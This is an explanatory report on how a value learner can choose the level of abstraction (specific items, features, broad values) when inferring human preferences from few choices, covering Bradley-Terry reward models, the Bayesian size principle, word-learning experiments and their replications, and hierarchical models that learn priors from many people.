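# Choosing the level of abstraction at which to learn human preferences from few examples

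## What is a level of abstraction in preference learning, and why does it matter?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning and statistics that infers what people want from their choices, ratings, demonstrations or statements. It is used in recommendation systems and in training chatbots to give answers people like. A system that makes such inferences is called a value learner. The level of abstraction is how general the learner's description of a preference is. A specific description might be "this patient likes Dr Moreau", and a more general one "this patient likes to be in charge of her own care". The level may matter little when the learner has thousands of choices from one person, because the data already cover most of what it has to predict, but when it has only five, most of its predictions depend on the level.

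### One patient, four lessons

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare assistant that watches a patient choose doctors. The patient keeps picking doctors who take the time to explain the treatment options, even when she has to wait longer for an appointment. By coincidence, all of them practise family medicine. Suppose the assistant has seen five such choices, and the patient now needs a heart specialist.

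At least four lessons fit the record. She may like these five doctors in particular, family doctors in general, or doctors who explain, or she may want people to respect her autonomy, in the clinic and everywhere else. Her past choices don't favor any one of these lessons, but the lessons can predict different choices when she meets new doctors. Suppose she meets two cardiologists. The first explains every option at length and then decides on the treatment himself. The second explains briefly and leaves the decision to the patient.

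| Lesson drawn from the five choices | Explains at length, decides himself | Explains briefly, patient decides |
|---|---|---|
| She likes these doctors | no prediction | no prediction |
| She likes family doctors | avoid | avoid |
| She likes doctors who explain | choose | avoid |
| She wants respect for her autonomy everywhere | avoid | choose |

Only the last of the four lessons also has consequences for her dentist, her lawyer and the care home she may one day move into.

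Ashkinaze and colleagues treat the last two lessons as one when they say that an assistant that had grasped the value of patient autonomy would recommend any doctor who communicates thoroughly. Surveys of patients suggest keeping the two separate. Among the French-speaking patients in *Validity of the French version of the Autonomy Preference Index*, 65% wanted to know everything about their illness and care, but only 16% wanted to make the decisions themselves, with or without the doctor's advice. *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, found a similar difference within individuals, whose wish for information and discussion stayed fairly constant while their wish for control varied with the decision. So concluding that a patient wants autonomy because they like explanations requires a further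 inference, which can be wrong.

### From choices to scores

The patient's record of choices is a small set of preference data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that developers collect such data because nobody can write down precisely what people want from a language model's output, so comparisons serve as a proxy. A reward model is a function fitted to those comparisons that scores options by how much a person would like them.

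Most reward models connect scores to choices through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If option A has score $r(A)$ and option B has score $r(B)$, the probability that the person chooses A is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which the formula makes the same prediction for two answers scored 101 and 100 as for two scored 1 and 0.

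In the doctor example, suppose a doctor's score is the sum of a weight $w_F$ if the doctor practises family medicine and a weight $w_E$ if the doctor explains at length. Suppose also that every doctor the patient turned down was a brisk specialist with neither feature, so the difference in score is $w_F + w_E$ each time. If a learner puts all the weight on family medicine ($w_F = 2$, $w_E = 0$), the formula gives each choice a probability of 0.88 and all five choices together a probability of about 0.53. The probabilities are the same if the learner puts all the weight on explaining or splits it evenly.

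If the patient chooses between a cardiologist who explains and a brisk family doctor, the difference in scores becomes $w_E - w_F$. The first learner gives the cardiologist a 0.12 probability of being chosen, the second 0.88, and the third 0.5. Fifty more choices like the first five would leave the three learners tied, because two possible reasons for a choice always occur together in them. Such examples are called confounded. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), states the general rule that comparisons can determine the weights only in directions that change the difference in scores.

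Besides confounding, a learner usually faces sparse feedback, meaning that it has few observations compared with the number of preferences it must predict. Feedback is usually sparse because each label requires somebody to read two answers and compare them. In one of their tests, Xu and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and had 25 labelled pairs for each user in the training set and 12 for each new user.

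Feedback is also noisy, because people sometimes choose against their own preferences. The patient might once have taken a brisk doctor because the doctor had a free slot that afternoon. The logistic formula allows for some noise. When one option leads by 2, the other still has about a 12% chance of being chosen. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the difference in scores by a reliability parameter $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the probability of choosing the option that leads by 2 is only 0.62. But the choice probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference, so we can't tell from one person's choices whether a preference is mild but followed reliably or strong but followed unreliably.

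Some departures from the formula have causes other than random error. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists several: preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number. A learner also can't simply replace scarce evidence with plentiful evidence. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *P-GenRM* that explicit statements such as "I prefer concise answers" are rare, while conversation histories contain much more information but also much more noise.

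### Two meanings of "level"

Calling a model of preferences "general" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the model describes broad values rather than features or single items. It can also mean that the model draws on data from many people rather than from one group or one person.

How general a preference is and how many people's data it draws on vary independently. A clinic's star ratings pool everyone's judgements, but their content is as specific as possible, with one number per doctor. A note in one patient's file saying that she insists on making her own decisions has very general content but draws only on her data. "People with chronic illnesses like doctors who explain" is intermediate in both respects.

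Wide pooling gives each estimate more data, but it works less well for people who differ from the rest. *PAFO* (2026) notes that the majority group usually dominates the data, so a reward model trained on all of it tends to learn the majority's preferences. Fitting each person separately avoids this but leaves less data for each estimate. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compared ways of sorting 30 users into like-minded groups, using 50 judgements from each user. Methods that began with a separate model for every user depended on unreliable individual estimates. Pooling the feedback within each group during sorting gave more stable results.

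With very little data, the fully pooled model is hard to beat. In Xu and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test, a single model shared by everyone predicted 78.1% of new users' choices. Their personalised method, using a large stock of unlabelled answers, predicted 81.0%, a gap not much bigger than the variation between runs. Several other personalised methods did worse than the shared model. On Reddit summaries, where each user in the training set had 100 labelled examples, the gain for new users was larger, from 64.3% to 70.1%.

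Liu and colleagues argue that the hard part for a statistician is deciding whether to estimate an average utility, a subgroup's, one person's, or some robust aggregate. That decision settles whose preferences to pool, but not what the model learns about them. A reward model fitted to our patient alone can still have learned nothing beyond "family doctors". The two questions interact, though, because a learner can use other patients' choices to infer which features usually matter, which helps it interpret her five choices.

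### The value generalisation problem

To serve people, a learner has to predict preferences it has not observed, so it cannot stay with items and claim nothing beyond the data. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) explains that people care about many outcomes on which they never act. For example, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had the chance to show it, say by running away from one. De Font-Reaulx calls the problem of predicting such preferences from the few that can be observed the value generalisation problem.

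The word "value" has several meanings. Lambert warns that in reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral or ethical principle. De Font-Reaulx uses it for any outcome a person cares about, paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. Elsewhere in this report, a value, such as autonomy, is broader than a feature and can underlie many separate preferences.

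In de Font-Reaulx's notation, $V$ is the function that gives a person's valuation of every outcome, $S$ is the part of $V$ that the person manages to communicate, and $V'$ is the learner's estimate of $V$. Even if $V'$ agrees with $V$ everywhere on $S$, the two can differ on any outcome outside $S$.

This differs from the better-known problem of underdetermination, in which one action fits several motives. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, perhaps because he wants anchovies, or perhaps because he thinks the can holds tuna. Better evidence about Ben's tastes and beliefs would help explain his action, but the value generalisation problem would remain even if the learner interpreted every action correctly. Our patient example involves both problems. The assistant can't tell from her choices whether she cares about family medicine or about explanations,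 and even if she told it, it would still not know what she wants from a lawyer.

Statistics about other people can sometimes fill the gap. Spotify, for example, predicts whether a listener will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx gives two reasons to doubt that this works everywhere. Many preferences depend on highly personal circumstances that have no good match in the population, and some outcomes, such as new technologies or new kinds of catastrophe, have no precedent. The problem also grows with the system's power, because a system that can affect almost anything has to predict many more preferences correctly than one that picks songs.

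*What is narrow value learning?*, an essay on the AI alignment forums, similarly ranks learners by the range of situations in which they give sensible results. A system that learns someone's taste in food is near the narrow end, and one that works out their life goals and helps achieve them is near the broad end. The essay also raises a difficulty for the definition of $V$, since people may not have developed criteria for judging situations that no human has yet seen. De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful, arguing that a person's values depend on one another in ways that make the unseen ones predictable.

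### Too narrow and too broad

A level that is too narrow fails to cover new cases. An assistant that has learned that a patient prefers "family doctors" will steer her away from the cardiologist she would have liked best. This is a real risk for language models, which followed the underlying value only 30% of the time in tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, looked for a related failure in longer conversations. They wrote histories for 100 synthetic users, each with ten preferences that come up in conversation and three that don't but follow from the same reasons. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products might also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. The language models they tested did worse on the unmentioned preferences. Part of this gap is probably due to inattention, because scores rose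 when the prompt included a reminder to review the user's past preferences. With the reminder, several models scored higher on the unmentioned preferences than they had on the mentioned ones without it. The GPT-5 models also improved but stayed below that level. The users were synthetic, another model did the grading, and each result comes from a single run, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

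A model that learns a preference at too broad a level will miss real exceptions to it. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models a memory file of user preferences, such as a taste for jokes and emojis, and had them write to people like court clerks, tax officials and loan officers. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences they should have left out.

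Reducing personalisation overall does not solve this problem. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of misuse but also ignored half of the preferences it should have followed. Models that applied more of the right preferences generally applied more of the wrong ones too. An explicit instruction to be selective worked better. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's misuse from 86% to 13% and reduced appropriate use by only four points, though GPT-5.2 still misapplied 22%.

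The large effect of an instruction suggests that the models can often identify where a preference stops applying. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested this directly. When asked only whether each preference applied, Gemma-4-31B correctly ruled out 99% of those that did not. When asked to write the message, it included the same preferences, with an average leakage score of 9.4 on a ten-point scale. A model can therefore identify an exception correctly and still fail to act on it. Jang and colleagues traced much of this failure to a bias in the decision about whether a preference applies. Just telling the models that they would have to write an answer afterwards pushed them towards "apply", although they could still distinguish preferences that applied from those that did not about as well as before.

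Exceptions also occur within one person's wishes about medical care. *Preferred problem solving and decision-making role in fertility treatment* asked 246 women who had been through an unsuccessful cycle of in vitro fertilisation about two imagined situations. Only 2% wanted to hand everything over to the doctor when the decisions were about fertility treatment, compared with 41% when they were about chest pain. The women's behaviour in a real emergency room may differ from their answers, but the contrast is large. A learner that watched these women in the fertility clinic and concluded that they wanted autonomy in all medical decisions would be wrong about chest pain for at least two in five of them. More observations from the clinic would not expose the mistake. The learner would have to ask about chest pain, or already know how people's wishes tend to change in an emergency.

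## How can a few examples favour one level over another?

Several lessons predicted the patient's five choices equally well. A learner can sometimes decide between such lessons by considering how the examples came about. Suppose a friend asks the patient to name three doctors she likes, and all three are family doctors. That would be a coincidence if she likes every doctor who explains, but expected if she likes only family doctors.

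### The size principle

Suppose 100 professionals in the patient's town, including lawyers and accountants, take the time to explain things. Twenty of them are doctors, and four of those are family doctors. The learner considers three concepts of what she likes: the 4 family doctors (prior probability 0.1), the 20 doctors (0.7), or all 100 professionals (0.2). The patient then names people at random from those who fit the true concept, and she may name the same person twice.

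If a concept has $s$ members, the chance that she names any particular one is $1/s$. Each draw is independent of the others, so the chance of a particular list $X$ of $n$ names under the concept $h$ is

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^n$$

when the concept contains everyone on the list, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle. Small concepts give more probability to the examples that fit them, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. To get the learner's new beliefs, we multiply each likelihood by the prior and divide by the total. After one family doctor the products are 0.1/4 = 0.025, 0.7/20 = 0.035 and 0.2/100 = 0.002, which add up to 0.062. Dividing by that sum gives the second row below.

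| Family doctors named | 4 family doctors | 20 doctors | 100 professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Two | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Three | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The middle concept leads after one example because its prior is seven times that of the narrow concept, while its size is only five times as large. Each further family doctor multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow concept by five, from 5:7 to 25:7 to 125:7, even though the middle concept also fits every name the patient gave. If her second name had been a cardiologist, the narrow concept's probability would have dropped to zero and the middle concept's would have risen to 0.99. Because this version assumes no noise, naming a cardiologist by mistake would have had the same effect.

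The size principle can't choose a level without the prior. The concept "these three doctors and nobody else" has only three members, so it gives the three names a higher likelihood than any concept in the table. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner with equal priors on every possible set of items would always choose the set containing only the examples, and so would never generalise. The learner avoids this by giving most such sets a prior of zero or close to it. Here the prior allows only three concepts, and the result depends heavily on that restriction.

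### Adults and children learning new words

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way when they learn a word. Someone who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep" might take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. In their first experiment, 22 students were asked to help a puppet who speaks another language pick out the objects he wants. They saw photographs of either one or three objects with a made-up name, then chose the other objects with that name from 24 pictures. The three objects came from a narrow category (three Dalmatians), a middle-level one (three different dogs) or a broad one (three different animals). The experiment used vegetables and vehicles in the same way.

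The researchers also ran two experiments with toys, each with 36 children aged three and four. The table shows the percentage of test objects that the adults and the second group of children accepted.

| Labelled objects | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three Dalmatians | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
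| Three different dogs | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three different animals | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

(The figures average over animals, vegetables and vehicles, and these children saw terriers in place of Dalmatians.)

The size principle predicts the drop from 76% to 16%. Two more Dalmatians are consistent with every meaning that the first one allowed, so a learner who only eliminated contradicted meanings would have no reason to narrow the word's meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum call the inference a response to a suspicious coincidence. Their second experiment with children also separated the effect of seeing more examples from that of hearing the word more often. The experimenter labelled either one toy three times or three toys once each, and children interpreted the word narrowly only when they saw three toys.

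A Bayesian model built on the adults' own similarity ratings matched the adults' average answers with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the prior of middle-level categories such as "dog" by ten, a number they chose to fit the data. The model fit the children's answers without that extra bias. So adults seem to start with a strong expectation that a new word refers to a middle-level category, which Xu and Tenenbaum suggest comes from long experience of how people use words.

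### Do the results hold up?

*Learning Words in Space and Time* (Spencer, Perone and colleagues, 2011) instead attributes the narrow reading to perception and memory. Three near-identical Dalmatians side by side are easy to compare, and comparing them draws attention to the details they share. If so, the narrow reading should disappear when people see the examples one at a time. When 19 adults saw the objects together, acceptance of middle-level matches fell from 48% with one example to 11% with three. When another 20 saw them one after the other, acceptance rose from 31% to 53%. Showing six examples instead of three did not bring the narrow reading back, although the size principle predicts that more examples should strengthen it.

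This would be a serious problem for the Bayesian account, since people rarely meet their examples all at once, and neither would a value learner. But the sequential experiments also differed from the original in showing participants the three-example trials before the one-example trials. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, varied the timing, the order and two other details across 12 online experiments with 50 people each. When the one-example trials came first, the effect was large whether people saw the objects together or in sequence (standardised differences between 1.1 and 1.4). When the three-example trials came first, the effect vanished, and in an exact replication of Spencer and colleagues' design it reversed.

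Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three peppers treat the single pepper that follows as a fourth example, and so read it narrowly too. It made no difference whether the single pepper had the same made-up name as the earlier three, which doesn't quite fit this explanation. Order still seems to be the main cause, though. Spencer and colleagues had run two checks with simultaneous presentation and three-example trials first, and took them to show that order was not a problem. In those checks acceptance fell by only 8 and 4 points, against 38 in their main replication. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation...*, also found the effect with both sequential and simultaneous presentation. They tested 511 people online, mostly comparing different people, which avoids order effects.

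The other challenge concerns what learners know beforehand. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) simulated the Bayesian model with more and fewer categories in its hypothesis space. The effect grew with the number of categories, which makes sense, since a child who has no concept of "Labrador" can't narrow the word down to Labradors. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 41 children and asked the parents which category names each child knew. Acceptance of middle-level matches fell from 26% to 0% among children who knew fewer categories, while those who knew more showed no effect. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which used ribbons to make some of the toys distinct.

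That is the opposite of the prediction, and it remains unexplained. But the evidence is weak, because splitting 41 children by knowledge and condition leaves about ten in each cell, the second experiment reused the one-example group from the first, and the knowledge scores came from parents.

In a 2021 paper also called *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins and colleagues built a rival model out of simulated neural activity. It fitted the 2011 data better than a Bayesian model did, including the reversal. But timing and order changed together in those data, so the better fit doesn't show which of the two the model should explain. The accounts do differ, though. *Word learning as category formation* describes the Bayesian approach as global, because it scores each hypothesis against all the input so far, whereas people have limited memory. A value learner that stores every choice on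 a computer doesn't have that limit, so whether the size principle's assumptions hold matters more for it than whether people follow the principle.

### Moral rules and whom they bind

Preferences about conduct raise the same problem of level. A child who hears that it is wrong to break promises could read the rule narrowly, as a ban on breaking one's own, or broadly, as a demand to minimise promise-breaking by anyone, which is the utilitarian reading. People mostly read such rules narrowly. Some researchers attribute this to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle can explain it, even though the evidence children get is scant and fits both readings.

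May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, lays out the argument as Nichols developed it in a later book. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but they are about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one, because $(10/6)^{12} \approx 460$. A narrow rule against breaking my own promises covers a subset of the broken promises that a broad rule covers, just as the faces of the small die are a subset of those on the large one. If half of the wrongs that adults object to under the broad rule were failures to stop somebody else, five objections in a row to things a person did would have a probability of 1/32 under the broad rule and 1 under the narrow rule.

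May thinks Nichols's account is incomplete. Many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, so a theory has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. Nichols can reply that learners widen a rule when they see evidence for a wider one. May also doubts that this kind of inference explains how adults change their minds. Many Americans came to accept gay people after someone they already loved came out, which looks more like resolving an inconsistency than correcting a sample.

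The examples are also skewed towards actions, because parents mostly correct what they see a child do. If they would do this whether the rule was narrow or broad, a long run of corrected actions is to be expected either way and gives the child no reason to prefer the narrow rule.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, applied the principle to the other meaning of "level", how many people a description covers. A norm may bind everyone or only one group. They showed 480 adults and 120 children violations of a new rule, sampled from one of two unfamiliar groups. Adults and children aged seven and eight used the statistical evidence to judge whether the rule also applied to the other group. Children aged five and six tended to extend the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence.

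If the two groups are equally large and violations are drawn at random, each violator has a one-in-two chance of coming from the first group under a universal rule, so three violators from that group favour a group-only rule by 8 to 1. A learner who started with even priors would then be 89% sure that the rule binds only that group, but one who started out 90% sure that rules bind everybody would be only 47% sure of it.

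Partington and colleagues found that both adults and children inferred universal rules more often than a Bayesian model with unbiased priors. A prior in favour of wide rules would produce that result, as would treating the violations as a less than random sample. On the account in Nichols's book, people can also learn what kinds of rules to expect, which amounts to learning the prior.

### From concepts to models with parameters

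A concept that contains 20 doctors has nothing to adjust. Most models of preferences do, and for them the counterpart of $(1/s)^n$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a whole model $M$ gives the data $D$, averaged over the settings $\theta$ of its parameters:

$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid \theta, M)\, P(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

A flexible model can match many different data sets. Its probabilities over all possible data sets must add up to one, so it assigns a lower probability to each data set it can match, just as a large concept assigns a lower probability to each of its members.

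Suppose the assistant offers the patient four family doctors and four specialists, all of whom explain, and she says yes or no to each. A model at the level of "doctors who explain" has a single acceptance rate for all eight. A more specific model has separate rates for family doctors and specialists. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of a particular sequence of $k$ yeses in $n$ offers, averaged over the rate, is $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$.

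| She accepts | One shared rate | Separate rates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 family doctors, 3 of 4 specialists | 1/72 | 1/100 | Shared, 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 of 4 family doctors, 2 of 4 specialists | 1/252 | 1/150 | Separate, 1.7 to 1 |
| 4 of 4 family doctors, 0 of 4 specialists | 1/630 | 1/25 | Separate, 25 to 1 |

The top row shows the penalty for flexibility. At their best-fitting values, separate rates give the data a probability of 0.105 and the shared rate gives only 0.049, yet the marginal likelihood favours the shared rate. Predicting the answers one at a time shows why. After four yeses to family doctors, the shared model gives a yes to the first specialist a probability of 5/6, while the model with separate rates has no data on specialists and starts again from 1/2. Having to learn a second rate from scratch lowers its marginal likelihood. Its better fit makes up for this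 when there are four refusals, but not when there is only one.

Researchers don't have to add a separate penalty for each extra parameter here, unlike with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which Jenkins and colleagues used to compare their models. But the result depends on the prior over the rates, and with eight answers the prior's effect can be large.

The usual alternative is held-out prediction, in which we hide some of the data, fit the model to the rest, and measure how well it predicts the hidden part. If we hide each of the eight answers in turn and multiply the predictions, the top row gives 0.019 for the shared rate and 0.018 for separate rates, nearly a tie. The second row gives 0.004 and 0.010. The same model wins each row as before, but the margins have moved towards the flexible model because the marginal likelihood also counts the predictions a model makes before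 it has learned much, while this test only counts predictions based on seven other answers.

With five or ten observations and a prior that there is good reason to trust, I expect the marginal likelihood to make better use of the data. Held-out prediction is safer when the prior is a guess, though it needs enough data to hide some. Neither method helps with confounded examples. If we hide one of the patient's original five choices and predict it from the other four, "family medicine" and "explains" both predict it correctly. A more demanding test holds out a different kind of situation, as Jenkins and colleagues did when they fitted their models to some experiments and then predicted a new one with the parameters fixed.

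### Averaging over levels

A learner that compares levels can average over them instead of choosing one. After the patient has named a single family doctor, the most probable concept is "doctors who explain", at 0.56. A learner that commits to this concept assigns probability 1 to her liking a cardiologist who explains. A learner that averages adds the probabilities of every concept that includes the cardiologist, 0.56 + 0.03, and gets a probability of about 0.60.

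The average is the better forecast if the learner's probabilities are right. Suppose a forecast's error is its squared distance from the outcome (1 if she likes the cardiologist, 0 if not). The committed learner has an expected error of about 0.40, because it is completely wrong 40% of the time, compared with about 0.24 for the averaging learner. The two learners can also lead to different actions. If a bad referral does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the assistant should recommend the cardiologist only above a probability of 0.75, so only the committed learner would make the recommendation.

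People's answers look more like averaging too. When Xu and Tenenbaum made their model rely on its single best hypothesis, it no longer reproduced the graded judgements that people make after one example. It also generalised from three different dogs exactly as it did from one Dalmatian, whereas people were more confident after the three dogs. Averaging helps less as evidence accumulates. After three family doctors, the narrow concept has 95% of the probability, so averaging gives almost the same answer as using the best hypothesis alone. Averaging can't correct for a list of concepts that leaves out the right one, or for a likelihood that rests on a false assumption about where the examples came from.

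### When the system picks the options

The derivation assumed that the patient draws her examples at random from what she likes, but in preference learning the system usually picks the options. A recommender decides what to show, and a person who labels a chatbot's answers sees the two that the developers selected.

Suppose a booking page offers the patient a family doctor who explains next to a brisk specialist, three times over, and she picks the family doctor each time. All three concepts include the family doctor and exclude the specialist, so each gives every choice a probability of 1. The likelihoods cancel and the priors stay where they were:

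| Three family doctors chosen | 4 family doctors | 20 doctors | 100 professionals | She would like a cardiologist who explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She drew the names at random | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| The system picked the options | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The same three doctors support opposite predictions. An assistant that applied the size principle to its own booking page would be almost sure that she doesn't want the cardiologist, even though it has no evidence about that. It could also reinforce its mistake, because it would conclude that she likes family doctors and offer her more of them, and each one she accepted would multiply the odds by another five.

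People adjust for where examples come from, at least to some extent. In another 2007 study, summarised in their word-learning paper, Xu and Tenenbaum had an experimenter either point out three similar objects as "feps" or point out one and ask the learner to find two more. Children got a sticker for finding the right ones, which gave them good reason to pick objects that looked like the first. Learners saw much the same three examples either way, but they interpreted the word narrowly when the experimenter had chosen all three and more broadly when they had chosen two themselves.

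The original study was small, with 14 adults and 24 children. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) repeated it five times. All five effects were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. When the results were pooled with the original data, the standardised difference was 0.53, about a third of the original estimate for adults. It was 0.71 in the largest replication, which recruited 500 people and registered its sample size in advance. So the effect is probably real and of moderate size. But it concerns the meanings of words, and people may be better or worse at making the same adjustment when they infer what somebody likes.

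A system that chooses which options to show can still learn about level from what the patient turns down. Suppose each menu has a family doctor and a cardiologist, both of whom explain. If she likes only family doctors who explain, she picks the family doctor every time. If she likes all doctors who explain, or all professionals who do, both options are acceptable and she picks the family doctor half the time. Three choices of the family doctor therefore have a probability of 1 under the narrow concept and 1/8 under each of the others. Updating the priors on these choices gives probabilities of 0.47 for family doctors, 0.41 for all doctors and 0.12 for all professionals. After five such choices, the probability of the narrow concept would be 0.78.

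The size principle applies again, but size here means the number of acceptable options on the menu, not the number in the world. To use it, the learner has to record everything it offered, because a log of only the doctors she chose would be identical in all of these cases.

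## How can a learner acquire general structure from many people's few choices?

The calculations in the last section assumed prior probabilities of 0.7 for "doctors who explain" and 0.1 for "family doctors". A learner that serves many people can instead estimate its prior from their choices. Five choices are weak evidence about one patient, but five from each of a thousand patients are strong evidence about what patients are like in general, which helps the learner interpret the next patient's five. The usual tool is a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the upper levels act as learned priors for the lower ones.

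### Goodman's bags of marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the idea in 1955 with a stack of bags of marbles. Suppose we empty several bags and find that some hold only black marbles and the others only white. We then draw one black marble from a new bag. We can reasonably conclude that the rest of that bag is black too, because every bag so far has been uniform in color. Without the earlier bags, one marble would normally be poor evidence about a whole bag. The belief that all bags in the stack are uniform is an overhypothesis. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses the word for any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers.

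Their model starts from counts. If five marbles from bag 7 include four black ones, the count for that bag is $y_7 = [4, 1]$. Each bag $i$ also has a colour distribution $\theta_i$, the true proportions of colours inside it, which the learner has to infer. Two further parameters describe the whole stack. The average colour mix is $\beta$. The other parameter, $\alpha$, is small when each bag is nearly uniform and large when each bag has about the same mix as the stack. In statistical notation,

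$$\theta_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\beta), \qquad y_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(\theta_i)$$

where the Dirichlet is a standard probability distribution over sets of proportions. With two colours we can write $\beta$ for the average share of black. If we have drawn $n$ marbles from a bag and $k$ were black, the probability that the next one is black is

$$P(\text{next is black}) = \frac{\alpha\beta + k}{\alpha + n}$$

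The formula works as if we had already drawn $\alpha$ marbles from the bag, a share $\beta$ of them black. The table shows what one black marble from a new bag implies in three cases.

| What the learner believes about the stack | α | β | Probability that the next marble is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags are nearly uniform, half of them black | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.05/1.1 = 0.95 |
| Bags are all mixed, about a quarter black | 10 | 0.25 | 3.5/11 = 0.32 |
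| Nothing learned yet | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 |

In the second case the black marble has hardly mattered, since the probability was already 0.25 before the draw.

The learner has to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ too. Kemp and colleagues gave it a vague prior over both and applied Bayes' rule to all the bags at once. They compared it with a learner whose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were fixed at the values in the bottom row. Both learners saw 20 marbles from each of 20 bags, ten bags all black and ten all white, and then one black marble from a new bag. The learner that estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ expected 99% of the new bag's marbles to be black, and the fixed learner expected 75%. The fixed learner also expected 75% after 20 bags of mixed marbles, because nothing it learned about one bag could affect its beliefs about another.

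People seem to have overhypotheses of this kind. In a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for the share who were obese. Many explained that skin colour is uniform within a tribe but body weight varies. The hierarchical model gave the same pattern after Kemp and colleagues trained it on 20 invented tribes in which skin colour was uniform and body weight varied.

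### From marbles to patients

Each patient can be treated as a bag and each of her choices as a marble, whether she makes it in the clinic, at the dentist's or in a lawyer's office. A black marble is a choice that keeps her in control. If the learner has seen her make one such choice, in the clinic, the probability that she will want control in the lawyer's office depends on other people's records. If those records give $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, people are consistent across their lives, and the probability is 0.95. If they give $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it is 0.32. The same choice supports a broad lesson about autonomy in the first population and almost none in the second, so a learner can find out from other people's choices how far to generalise from hers.

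This version is too simple because it treats all of a person's choices as interchangeable. The fertility patients in the first section were far more willing to let a doctor decide about chest pain than about fertility treatment. A single $\alpha$ would show that people are inconsistent but not where. A better model would give each kind of decision its own $\beta$.

Other people's choices can also help when one person's examples confound two features. Our patient's five choices reveal only the sum of her weights on family medicine and on explaining, $w_F + w_E$. Suppose earlier patients faced choices that separated the two features, and their weights on explaining average 1 with a variance of 1, while their weights on family medicine average 0 with a variance of 0.1. The learner therefore expects her weights to sum to 1. If her choices show that the sum is 2.1, and we assume normal distributions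 and independent weights, Bayes' rule divides the extra 1.1 in proportion to the variances. It adds 1.0 to explaining and 0.1 to family medicine, which gives estimates of $w_E = 2.0$ and $w_F = 0.1$. With these weights, the probability that she prefers a cardiologist who explains to a brisk family doctor is 0.87. Her own choices alone allow any probability from 0.11 to 0.89, provided that neither weight is negative.

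That division, though, comes entirely from assuming that she resembles the earlier patients, not from her own choices. If she is the rare person who does care about family medicine, the learner will have high confidence in the wrong answer, and more choices of the same kind won't correct the error.

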